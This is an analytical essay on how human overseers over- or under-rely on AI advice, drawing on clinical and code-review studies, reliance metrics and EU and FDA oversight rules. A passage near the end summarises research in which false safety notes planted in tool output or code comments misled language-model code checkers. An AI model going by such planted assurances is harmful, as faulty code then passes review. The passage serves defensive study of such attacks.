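weight on AI = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

When the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate, the ideal weight for the AI's estimate is 0.5. If the pathologist is typically off by 20 percentage points and the AI by 10, the ideal weight is 400 / 500, or 0.8. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, which is too little for advice as good as their own judgement. They also cite a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54. That would be under-reliance if the AI were much more accurate than the doctors.

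Giving people access to a good AI system doesn't guarantee that its knowledge will inform their decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors using it may never have received answers that good, because an answer depends on what the user types in, so the gap doesn't show that they ignored good advice. In a later trial by Everett and colleagues, a customised system gave doctors its analysis and they scored almost as well as the AI, so they evidently accepted much of what they saw. Training doctors in how to question the AI might therefore close more of the gap than encouraging them to trust it.

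Other professionals do seem to have dismissed advice they had seen, including the Copenhagen dispatchers and the veterinary radiologists who kept nearly all their disputed findings. People may also be stricter with an AI because it is an AI. Goulas and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, found that graders corrected an AI more than they corrected a human. This is an error only if the AI's grades were at least as good as the human's, since worse grades should be corrected more.

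### What makes each error more likely

Experience protects people from wrong advice in some studies and hardly at all in others. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 radiology residents to choose the next step for 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with a written report and an AI's cancer risk estimate, which was sometimes deliberately wrong.

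| Residents | Correct with a right estimate | Correct with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The senior residents noticed the bad estimates. Their median confidence in the AI was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, while the juniors' dropped only from 4 to 3. But the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues had far longer careers, and their accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points when the AI was wrong.

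One difference is that the residents read written findings, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. The wrong estimates shown to the residents were also 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones, so a senior resident could see that a report describing an obvious tumour did not fit a low risk. Experience probably protects people to the extent that it lets them see when advice conflicts with the evidence. This would also explain why, as IT之家 reports, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in the analysts' trial, where both options fitted the evidence and even an expert had no conflict to see. With only 50 analysts, though, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

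Experienced overseers may be more likely to reject right advice. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI overall, which is useful only if they mainly ignored its wrong estimates. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with their existing impression.

General training in AI does not seem to substitute for knowing the subject. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled doctors who had taken training in AI literacy. A doctor can know that models make mistakes and still be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

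Time pressure has a less consistent effect. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied more on the AI when they were short of time, but they did not abandon correct judgements more often. When they did abandon one, their estimates ended up further from the truth. Some other studies have found more dependence on automation under time pressure, and others have found less. A hurried reviewer may accept an answer to save effort, or ignore the AI because reading its output takes time. The effect probably depends on whether accepting or ignoring the AI is quicker. If approving a change takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, a hurried reviewer will tend to approve it.

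Confidence is easy to misread as a predictor of reliance on AI, because the relationship depends on when confidence is measured. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates later relied less on the AI, but those who were more confident *while* using the AI had relied on it more. Agreeing with the AI may have produced some of that later confidence, which would make it a result of reliance rather than a cause. A reviewer who feels sure after reading the AI's verdict should therefore check how sure she was before reading it.

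Low confidence doesn't guarantee that people use good advice fully, either. Reliable advice should move a reviewer most when her confidence is near 50%, but she may adjust too little, as unsure participants did in the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues.

Wrong advice is harder to recognise on difficult tasks, especially when the output is harder to check than to produce. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals think aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less as a result. Judging participants only by how much they completed would therefore have favoured those who were more likely to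 hand in invalid solutions.

Accountability can make people more or less likely to defer to a machine, depending on what they have to answer for. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But professionals may instead have to answer for departing from the machine's advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

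A doctor who knows this might follow a recommendation she believes is wrong. Say she is 70% sure the AI is mistaken. If she overrules it, she has a 30% chance of harming the patient and facing a lawsuit in which the AI's advice counts against her. If she follows it, the chance of harm is 70%, but she can tell the court she did what the system recommended. Her judgment of the advice is sound, but her decision is still bad for the patient. Teaching her about automation bias would not help, because she isn't biased. The hospital would have to make it safer for her to record why she disagrees.

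The rule can also be too harsh on people who follow the AI. If a firm disciplines reviewers for every faulty change they approve but never asks about the sound changes they hold up, the reviewers will learn to reject good advice. Accountability for accuracy has to cover both kinds of error.

### Signs of each error

A manager can't detect either error from a single decision, because a reviewer can have good reasons for following wrong advice or rejecting right advice. Patterns over many decisions are more informative, but each also has an innocent explanation that the manager should rule out.

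| Pattern | Possible error | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's reasons repeat the AI's wording and add nothing | Following wrong advice | The AI had covered every relevant point |
| She changed her recorded view and can't name a fact that changed it | Following wrong advice | The AI's record alone justified the change |
| Reviewers almost never report a fault that the AI did not flag | Following by omission | Such faults are rare |
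| She examines the AI's reasons only when its verdict contradicts hers | Either error | She has little time, and disagreements deserve more of it |
| Reviewers close warnings within seconds | Rejecting right advice | Most of the system's warnings are false alarms |
| Verdicts that reviewers overruled often turn out to have been right | Rejecting right advice | Wrongly accepting does far more harm than wrongly rejecting |

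The last pattern is the easiest to misjudge. The payments reviewer needs 90% confidence to approve a change, so she should hold up a change that she is 82% sure is safe. If she holds up 100 such changes, about 82 will turn out to have been safe, and a manager might conclude that she distrusts the AI when she has only applied the right threshold. The manager would have better grounds for concern if she often merged changes that the AI had correctly called unsafe, because the serious harm a faulty merge can do doesn't justify merging them.

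Asking reviewers how much they relied on the AI probably will not settle the matter, since so few of the analysts mentioned their agent. The analysts' reasons sounded like their own partly because the agent had supplied good ones. Asking reviewers about the option they did not choose may reveal more. Turner's standard is that anyone who signs an analysis should be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions. A reviewer who accepted the agent's way of measuring the retry code could meet that standard by saying what the result would be if every double charge counted as a failure. If she has not thought about this, she can still find out before the change is merged.

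## Keeping oversight independent when overseers learn from the AI

A firm that wants its reviewers to make fewer mistakes will probably track how often they are right. That figure can rise while the reviewers get worse at stopping the AI's errors. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. One reviewer judges the outputs independently, and another has learned to defer to the AI most of the time.

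| | Independent reviewer | Deferring reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected | 95 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Correct decisions | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| Errors passed | 10 | 40 |
| Approved outputs that are wrong | 1.2% | 4.1% |

The deferring reviewer makes 46 more correct decisions than the independent reviewer but passes four times as many errors. Someone who approved everything unread would be right even more often, 95% of the time, but would catch no errors. The deferring reviewer's approval is also weak evidence that an output is good, because she approves 98% of good outputs and 80% of wrong ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the independent reviewer.

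Her beliefs may still be reasonable. Of the 135 outputs that the independent reviewer rejects, only 40, or 30%, are wrong. A person who knew this and had to say whether a rejected output was wrong should answer "probably not" every time. The firm would then lose all 40 useful warnings.

The deferring reviewer passes 30 more errors than the independent reviewer but rejects 76 fewer good outputs. The independent reviewer is therefore the better choice if passing an error does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting a good output. For the payments change, where passing an error does nine times as much harm, the independent reviewer's mistakes do 185 units of harm and the deferring reviewer's do 379.

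### Accuracy and detection in clinical studies

Real reviewers show a milder version of this trade-off. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) brings together seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. The published counts, added together, show how the clinicians did on the cases the AI got wrong.

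| Task | Accuracy, before and after seeing the AI | Right answers where the AI was wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% → 77% | 223 → 203 (of 306) |
| Heart traces | 59% → 66% | 83 → 72 (of 252) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% → 88% | 50 → 55 (of 64) |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% → 78% | 485 → 414 (of 852) |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% → 80% | 397 → 339 (of 860) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% → 84% | 635 → 546 (of 869) |
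| Colorectal lesions | 77% → 80% | 1,494 → 1,199 (of 2,865) |

Accuracy rose in all seven studies. But in six of them, when the AI was wrong, clinicians changed between 9% and 20% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. The spinal X-ray study was the exception, but the AI was wrong only 64 times in that study.

In four of the studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the two together did no better than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts fit that description only partly, because doctors in the bleeding study went wrong far more often by keeping their own answers than by deferring to the AI. They kept 649 wrong answers when the AI was right, and gave up 75 right answers for the AI's wrong ones. A manager who looked only at accuracy would therefore tell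 these doctors to follow the AI more, and they would then probably catch even fewer of its mistakes.

### Errors shared within a case

People and AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and seeing the AI's output can increase this overlap. Sánchez reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

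The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary screening. Still, the AI had only left the cancers unmarked, so these readers had no false claim to resist. An explanation could affect code reviewers in the same way. If the description of the payments change discusses identifiers and tests at length, its readers may all think about those and overlook refunds.

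### Cascades through later reviewers

Errors spread further when reviewers see one another's verdicts. Suppose half of all payments changes are safe and the AI calls this one safe, which makes it 75% likely to be safe. A reviewer with no view of her own passes this on as "looks safe to me". A colleague treats her comment and the AI's verdict as two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and arrives at 90%. The next colleague counts three pieces of evidence and arrives at 96%. The correct figure is still 75%, because all the approvals are based on one AI verdict.

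Careful reviewers can produce a similar result. In the earlier count of 1,000 payments changes, the reviewer's best yes-or-no answer was always the AI's, even when her own reading of the code pointed the other way, so nobody can learn from her answer what she saw in the code. Economists call it an information cascade when people sensibly follow those before them and their private evidence stops reaching the group.

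A colleague's approval may sway people about as much as an AI's. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Earlier judgments can also sway AI reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) describes work by Shahriar and colleagues, who told language models that an earlier automated analysis had marked a piece of code as safe or vulnerable. These cues influenced all eight models, mainly by changing how willing they were to report a fault. They had less effect on the models' ability to tell faulty code from sound code. None of these experiments followed an error through a whole chain of reviewers, so it is unclear how far errors spread this way in practice.

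### Drift in the standards for judging the AI

An AI's record depends on the standards reviewers apply, and those standards can change. Suppose reviewers used to require every change to payments code to include a test of how it handles dropped connections. After six months of seeing AI-written changes without this test, most of them harmless, they stop asking for it. The AI's approval rate rises although its code is no better, and the improved record gives reviewers a reason to check even less.

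Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, looked for drift among 63 researchers at Duke University. Each rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea, then did so again, typically about three weeks later. The human idea was the same both times, though nobody had told the researchers it would return. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings were much less stable. The two sets of ratings had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect consistency, and one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed.

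Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the researchers' ratings to tune the system that selected the AI ideas. The newly selected ideas seemed better at first, but the gain disappeared once the team subtracted the change in ratings of the human idea. The study is better evidence that expert ratings are noisy than that they drift in one direction. It also had no group that never saw AI ideas, so it can't show that the AI caused any drift.

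A firm can check whether its reviewers' standards have changed by having them rate the same old code again. Suppose their average rating of AI-written code rises from 6.0 to 6.6 over a year, while their rating of a fixed sample of old code rises from 6.0 to 6.4. The old code hasn't changed, so only 0.2 points of the 0.6-point rise can count as improvement in the AI. The firm would have to hide the old code among new changes, because reviewers who recognise it may repeat their earlier rating.

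### Loss of skill

A reviewer may also lose the ability to find faults unaided. Most discussion of this risk goes back to a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopy, and used it on some examination dates but not others. The study covers only colonoscopies without AI, by 19 doctors with an average of 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

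The 6-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained after adjustment for differences between the patients. Its cause is less certain because the study was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised trial. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

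A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
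| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after, but the trial could have missed a moderate effect. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The two results may also both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss fades once the AI is gone. AI may even help newcomers. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, although they studied only six doctors. An overseer who uses AI for most of her work and is supposed to catch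 its errors the rest of the time resembles the Polish doctors more than the Norwegian ones.

### Separating what the overseer believes from what she reports

One proposed resolution is for the overseer to keep two judgements. She believes whatever her total evidence supports, including the AI's verdict, and acts on that belief if the decision is hers alone. But when other people will combine her judgement with the AI's, she separately reports what her own evidence supports. The payments reviewer would believe the change is 82% likely to be safe but report 60%, along with her reason.

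Suppose three reviewers like her each read a change that the AI has called safe. The code looks good to each of them for 60% of safe changes and 40% of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent of each other and of the AI's. If they report only final yes-or-no verdicts, all three repeat the AI's answer and the manager should stay at 75%. If they report their own impressions, she can multiply the odds:

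- when the code looked good to all three, 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 10, or 91%
- when it looked doubtful to all three, 3 × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 0.9, or 47%

With a threshold of 90%, she would approve the change in one case and delay it in the other. The reviewers have read the same code in both cases, and only the way they report it differs.

Reviewers need to record separately any facts they confirm with the AI's help. The payments reviewer checked that the identifiers stay the same on a retry and can vouch for that, but the AI directed her to them and may have passed over a worse problem. Her record might say, "60% before seeing the AI. It pointed to the identifiers. I checked them, and they stay the same on a retry." The manager can then count her own reading, the AI's verdict and the confirmed fact once each.

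Similarly, Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting an AI and then treat its output as one piece of evidence. He presents this as an untested conceptual framework.

### Whether people can keep the two apart

People can't subtract an AI's influence from their own thinking once they have seen its answer. If the payments reviewer has already read "safe" and is asked what she would have thought without it, she can only guess, and her guess will probably lean towards the AI. This is less of a problem if she records her judgement before she sees the AI's, because she then has nothing to subtract. The clinicians in the seven studies worked in this order. In the bleeding study, a hospital that kept the clinicians' first answers would have had 485 right answers on the cases that the AI got wrong, instead of 414.

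Recording her estimate first does not protect her from mistakes she learned from the AI on earlier cases. Suppose the AI has told her in a hundred explanations that unique identifiers prevent double charges. This is false if the shop creates a new identifier for every retry. When change 101 arrives, she looks for unique identifiers, finds them, and writes "80% safe" before opening the AI's verdict. Her estimate still contains the AI's mistake. Colleagues who learned from the same explanations will make it too, so three separate reports could provide little more evidence than one.

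The same lessons may have made her a better reviewer overall, and an overseer shouldn't refuse to learn something true because an AI taught it. Her firm needs to know how often she still catches errors that the AI misses. If that rate falls while her accuracy rises, her reports should count for less as a separate check, even if she honestly keeps them separate from the AI's.

Incentives can also undermine the separation. If a firm scores reviewers' first entries by how often they match the final decision, reviewers will learn to predict the AI. A reviewer whose warnings are right only 30% of the time will stop raising them unless she knows that her manager expects false alarms.

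### Comparing the safeguards

No single safeguard covers every way a check can lose its independence. The ratings below are judgements, since few experiments have compared the safeguards directly.

| Safeguard | Shared errors in a case | Cascades | Drifting standards | Loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second reader | Strong | Strong | Weak, if both readers use the AI daily | None |
| Reviewer who doesn't see the AI's arguments | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
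| Rotation through periods without AI | Weak | None | Moderate | Probably moderate |
| A different AI as checker | Moderate at best | Moderate, if it sees no earlier verdicts | Moderate, while its version stays fixed | None |

A blind second reader sees neither the AI's assessment nor the first reader's verdict. Suppose the firm in the opening example sends such a reader the 135 outputs that the independent reviewer rejected, mixed with others so that the reader can't tell which were rejected. This reader also catches 80% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and the two readers' mistakes are independent. If the firm rejects only what both readers reject, it stops 32 errors, passes 18, and loses about 10 good outputs. About 97% of its decisions are then correct, and it passes fewer than half as many errors as with the deferring reviewer. But if passing an error does more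 than about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a good output, the firm should reject everything that the first reader rejects. If the second reader instead saw the AI's arguments and caught only 20% of the errors, requiring both readers to reject an output would let 42 errors pass.

Having two people read each breast scan is expensive, and a good AI can sometimes replace part of that work. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or standard double reading. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which include those that readers had missed, were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). More reliance on AI therefore doesn't always mean more errors get through. However, the trial compared whole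 screening programmes, so it doesn't show how well readers catch the cancers that the AI misses.

Keeping a reviewer away from the AI's arguments costs less than adding a second reviewer. The AI can't talk her into an error, but she also misses any checkable facts in its explanation. A firm with two reviewers can get both benefits by having one examine only the code and the other test the AI's reasons. Tests on AI reviewers provide some support for isolation. Liu and Gao cite a study in which attackers hid false safety claims in code comments. Separating the code from comments that the model couldn't verify protected the model better than telling it to distrust them.

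The Polish doctors in the colonoscopy studies already alternated between days with and without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. If the Norwegian explanation is right and the effect fades after the AI is gone, rotating reviewers off the AI for several weeks at a time should protect their unaided skill better than one day in five. This is a guess based on two studies that differed in many other ways. Rotation also means that reviewers sometimes work without a tool that makes them more accurate, so a firm should schedule these periods where it has other protection against errors.

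### Using a different AI as a checker

A second AI is the cheapest safeguard, and its value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the coding agent calls 30 of 100 unsafe changes safe. If the second AI also misses 30% of unsafe changes, but its errors are independent of the agent's, it would let 9 of those 30 through. If it missed 60% of the changes the agent misjudged, 18 would get through.

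Different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce a match a third of the time, since each question had three wrong options. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across companies. Using another company's model as the checker therefore helps less than one might hope, and may help even less as models improve.

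Checkers also share a weakness in how they treat evidence. Liu and Gao studied language models that use notes from a program-analysis tool to look for security faults. They took 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one, and planted false notes indicating either that a missing safety check was present or that an existing check was missing.

False assurances lowered the detection of real faults by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. True notes barely improved accuracy. Across 11 model configurations from four companies, models generally accepted assurances and investigated alarms, though the strength of this pattern varied.

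Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. The instruction that had worked best, to treat assurances as claims that needed checking, failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then see which notes had failed before giving a verdict. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and a second model's by about half as much, though the second gain could be chance. In a small preliminary test, turning the tool's notes into a checklist reduced the number of pairs the model judged correctly from 10 of 30 to 5 or 6, because it tended to call the code safe once it had worked through the list.

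All the code was in C or C++, and the models saw each function on its own, so a checker that can run a whole program might do better. For the payments change, the firm should still withhold the coding agent's description from the checker. If the claim about identifiers matters, the firm can have the checker test it separately before the checker decides whether the change is safe.

### What the law asks of oversight

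The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to deliver them in a way that lets overseers understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias (over-reliance on the system's output), interpret that output and override it (consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

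These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Systems used in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement had faced a deadline of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards meant to support the high-risk rules are also late. By October, only one had appeared, on quality management.

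Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias doesn't ensure that they judge independently. Doctors with training in AI literacy still followed wrong advice, and the deferring reviewer who catches 10 errors in 50 could be fully aware of the bias and free to override the AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for placing the duty mainly on providers, which neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. Even a well-designed warning can fail if an employer allows only two minutes per case. Article 14 also doesn't explicitly require anyone to record a judgement before seeing the AI's output, or to measure how many errors overseers catch. The two-person rule comes closest to requiring independence, but "separately" doesn't necessarily mean that either person works without seeing the AI's match.

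The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a test of independent review for a different purpose, to decide whether software for clinicians counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is its final guidance on a 2016 law that exempts some of this software. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version dated 29 January 2026, lists four criteria that exempt software must meet. One is that the software is meant to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria come from the statute.

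Software that analyses medical images fails another of the criteria, so the AI tools for mammograms and colonoscopies remain devices however good their explanations are. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now treats time-critical use as a reason a clinician may be unable to independently review the basis for a recommendation, but has not settled which decisions are time-critical. According to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, the guidance warns of automation bias, especially when time is short.

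The criterion concerns whether the software is intended to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, and they may not actually do so. "Independently" also has a narrower meaning here than an overseer needs. A doctor who follows a recommendation's stated basis step by step and finds nothing wrong has reviewed it independently in this sense. But if the AI left out a crucial symptom, she may well have missed it too.

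## Measuring whether overseers revise by the right amount

A hospital can test whether its doctors notice when the AI leaves out a symptom by giving them cases where it has done so and counting how many doctors catch it. Asking doctors how much they trust the AI, or counting how often they agree with it, is easier but doesn't measure whether they changed their minds when they should have.

### Trust ratings and agreement rates

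In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues with law-school test questions, students who saw the AI's explanations rated their trust in it at 4.45 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for those who saw its probabilities and 3.80 for those who saw experts' explanations. These differences in trust could be due to chance, yet the groups' accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 72.5%. The students who saw probabilities were the least accurate but did not report the least trust.

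Ratings of explanations have the same weakness. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues found one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time, more often than any other format, but the people who read them accepted the most wrong answers.

Agreement with the AI is a measure of behaviour, but it includes cases where the reviewer would have given the same answer alone. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. They left out several that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so there is little evidence on how measures of appropriate reliance work with professionals.

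### Sorting answers by what changed

Better measures start from three facts about each case: whether the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer, and the reviewer's final answer were each right. Campagner and colleagues list the eight possible combinations. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 code changes as safe or unsafe, sees the AI's verdicts, and gives her final answers. She never changes her answer when the AI agrees with her, so only six combinations occur.

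| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 600 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 140 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 100 |

She agrees with the AI on 900 changes, or 90%. Cohen and colleagues use two measures that separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones:

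agreement with correct answers = right AI answers she gives / all right AI answers = 740 / 800 = 92.5%

error recovery = wrong AI answers for which she gives the right one / all wrong AI answers = 40 / 200 = 20%

These measures have to be reported together, because a reviewer who rejects every AI answer on yes-or-no questions has an error recovery of 100%. Recovery is harder when there are more than two options, as in the visual puzzles, where a student could reject the AI's panel and pick another wrong one. Recovery rates from different kinds of task are therefore not comparable.

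Both measures also include cases that reveal little about how she used the AI. She had already reached 600 of the 740 right answers by herself, and for 100 of the 200 wrong ones she had no right answer to defend. Max Schemmer and colleagues therefore use two ratios that count only the disagreements:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers she corrects by following the AI / wrong first answers where the AI was right = 140 / 200 = 70%

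relative self-reliance = right first answers she keeps / right first answers where the AI was wrong = 40 / 100 = 40%

If she had settled every disagreement at random, following the AI 70% of the time, the ratios would have been 70% and 30%. They would have added up to 100% however often she followed the AI. Hers add up to 110%, so she is only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

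The ratios leave out the 100 changes that she and the AI both got wrong, where the AI's agreement may have made her more confident in a mistake. They also don't measure how confident she was, and they count reasonable decisions as errors when they turn out wrong by chance. If an AI is right in 80% of disputes of a certain kind, she should follow it in all of them, but the ratios will still count one in five of those decisions as errors.

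### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with the problem of luck by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks one. A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they go with the AI. A person relies too much on the AI if their level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's.

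Say that 200 of the reviewer's 300 disagreements with the AI are about the logic of the code, and the AI is right in 160 of them. The other 100 are about how the payment provider behaves, which she knows more about, and she is right in 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on logic and the reviewer on the provider. The framework uses four scores:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of always following the AI and never following it. Here it is 80%.
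- The benchmark, R, is the ideal decision-maker's score. With 600 + 160 + 60 right answers, it is 82%.
- Rᵐ is the best score anyone could get at the reviewer's own reliance level.
- B is her actual score, 78%.

The gap between R and R₀, written Δ, is what combining the two sources could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

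The reviewer followed the AI in 200 of the 300 disagreements, exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, so Rᵐ is 82% and her reliance loss is zero. But she followed it in 150 disputes about logic and 50 about the provider, and her discrimination loss is (82 − 78) / 2 = 2. She needs to know which kinds of dispute the AI tends to be right about, and urging her to trust it more or less overall wouldn't teach her that. A colleague who always follows the AI scores 80%, with a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss, and does need to overrule it more often.

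Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reanalyse an earlier experiment with law-school test questions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations did not improve accuracy, and suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis showed that people did rely on it too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. A firm should therefore estimate Δ before it blames its reviewers for adding nothing to the AI.

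The benchmark is hard to estimate because it requires knowing how often each side is right in each kind of dispute, and there are no obvious kinds when every case is a different text. Treating each case as its own kind gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight. Guo and colleagues did this to get an upper limit, then confirmed their conclusions by grouping similar cases. Under this framework, someone who finds a third answer when both sides are wrong also gets no credit.

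It also assumes that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who can already work out everything relevant from the case and the AI's answer. That is reasonable if the explanation only restates the code, but wrong if it includes a test result the reviewer has never seen.

An easier way to judge overseers' revisions is to compare them with a fixed rule. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's top probability was well above its second-highest, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw those probabilities. The students recovered from more of the AI's errors than the rule did (37.5% against 31.2%), but followed far fewer of its right answers (75.8% against 95.0%). The researchers applied the rule to answers they already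 had, so it might do less well on new ones.

### How far a credence should have moved

Counting right and wrong answers doesn't show when a reviewer revises her belief in the right direction but too far. Suppose the payments reviewer's confidence rises from 60% to 90% when she sees the AI's verdict of "safe", before she reads its reasons. The verdict warranted 82%, so she moved 30 percentage points instead of 22.

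Percentage points are a poor unit for this, because going from 98% to 99% takes about as much evidence as going from 50% to 67%. The logarithm of the odds is a better one. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so on a logarithmic scale each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount wherever the person starts:

size of revision = ln(new odds) − ln(old odds)

Her revision was ln 9 − ln 1.5 = 1.79. The warranted revision was ln 4.5 − ln 1.5 = 1.10, so she revised her belief 1.6 times as much as she should have. She treated the verdict as though its likelihood ratio were 6, which would be correct if the AI called 15% of unsafe changes safe instead of 30%.

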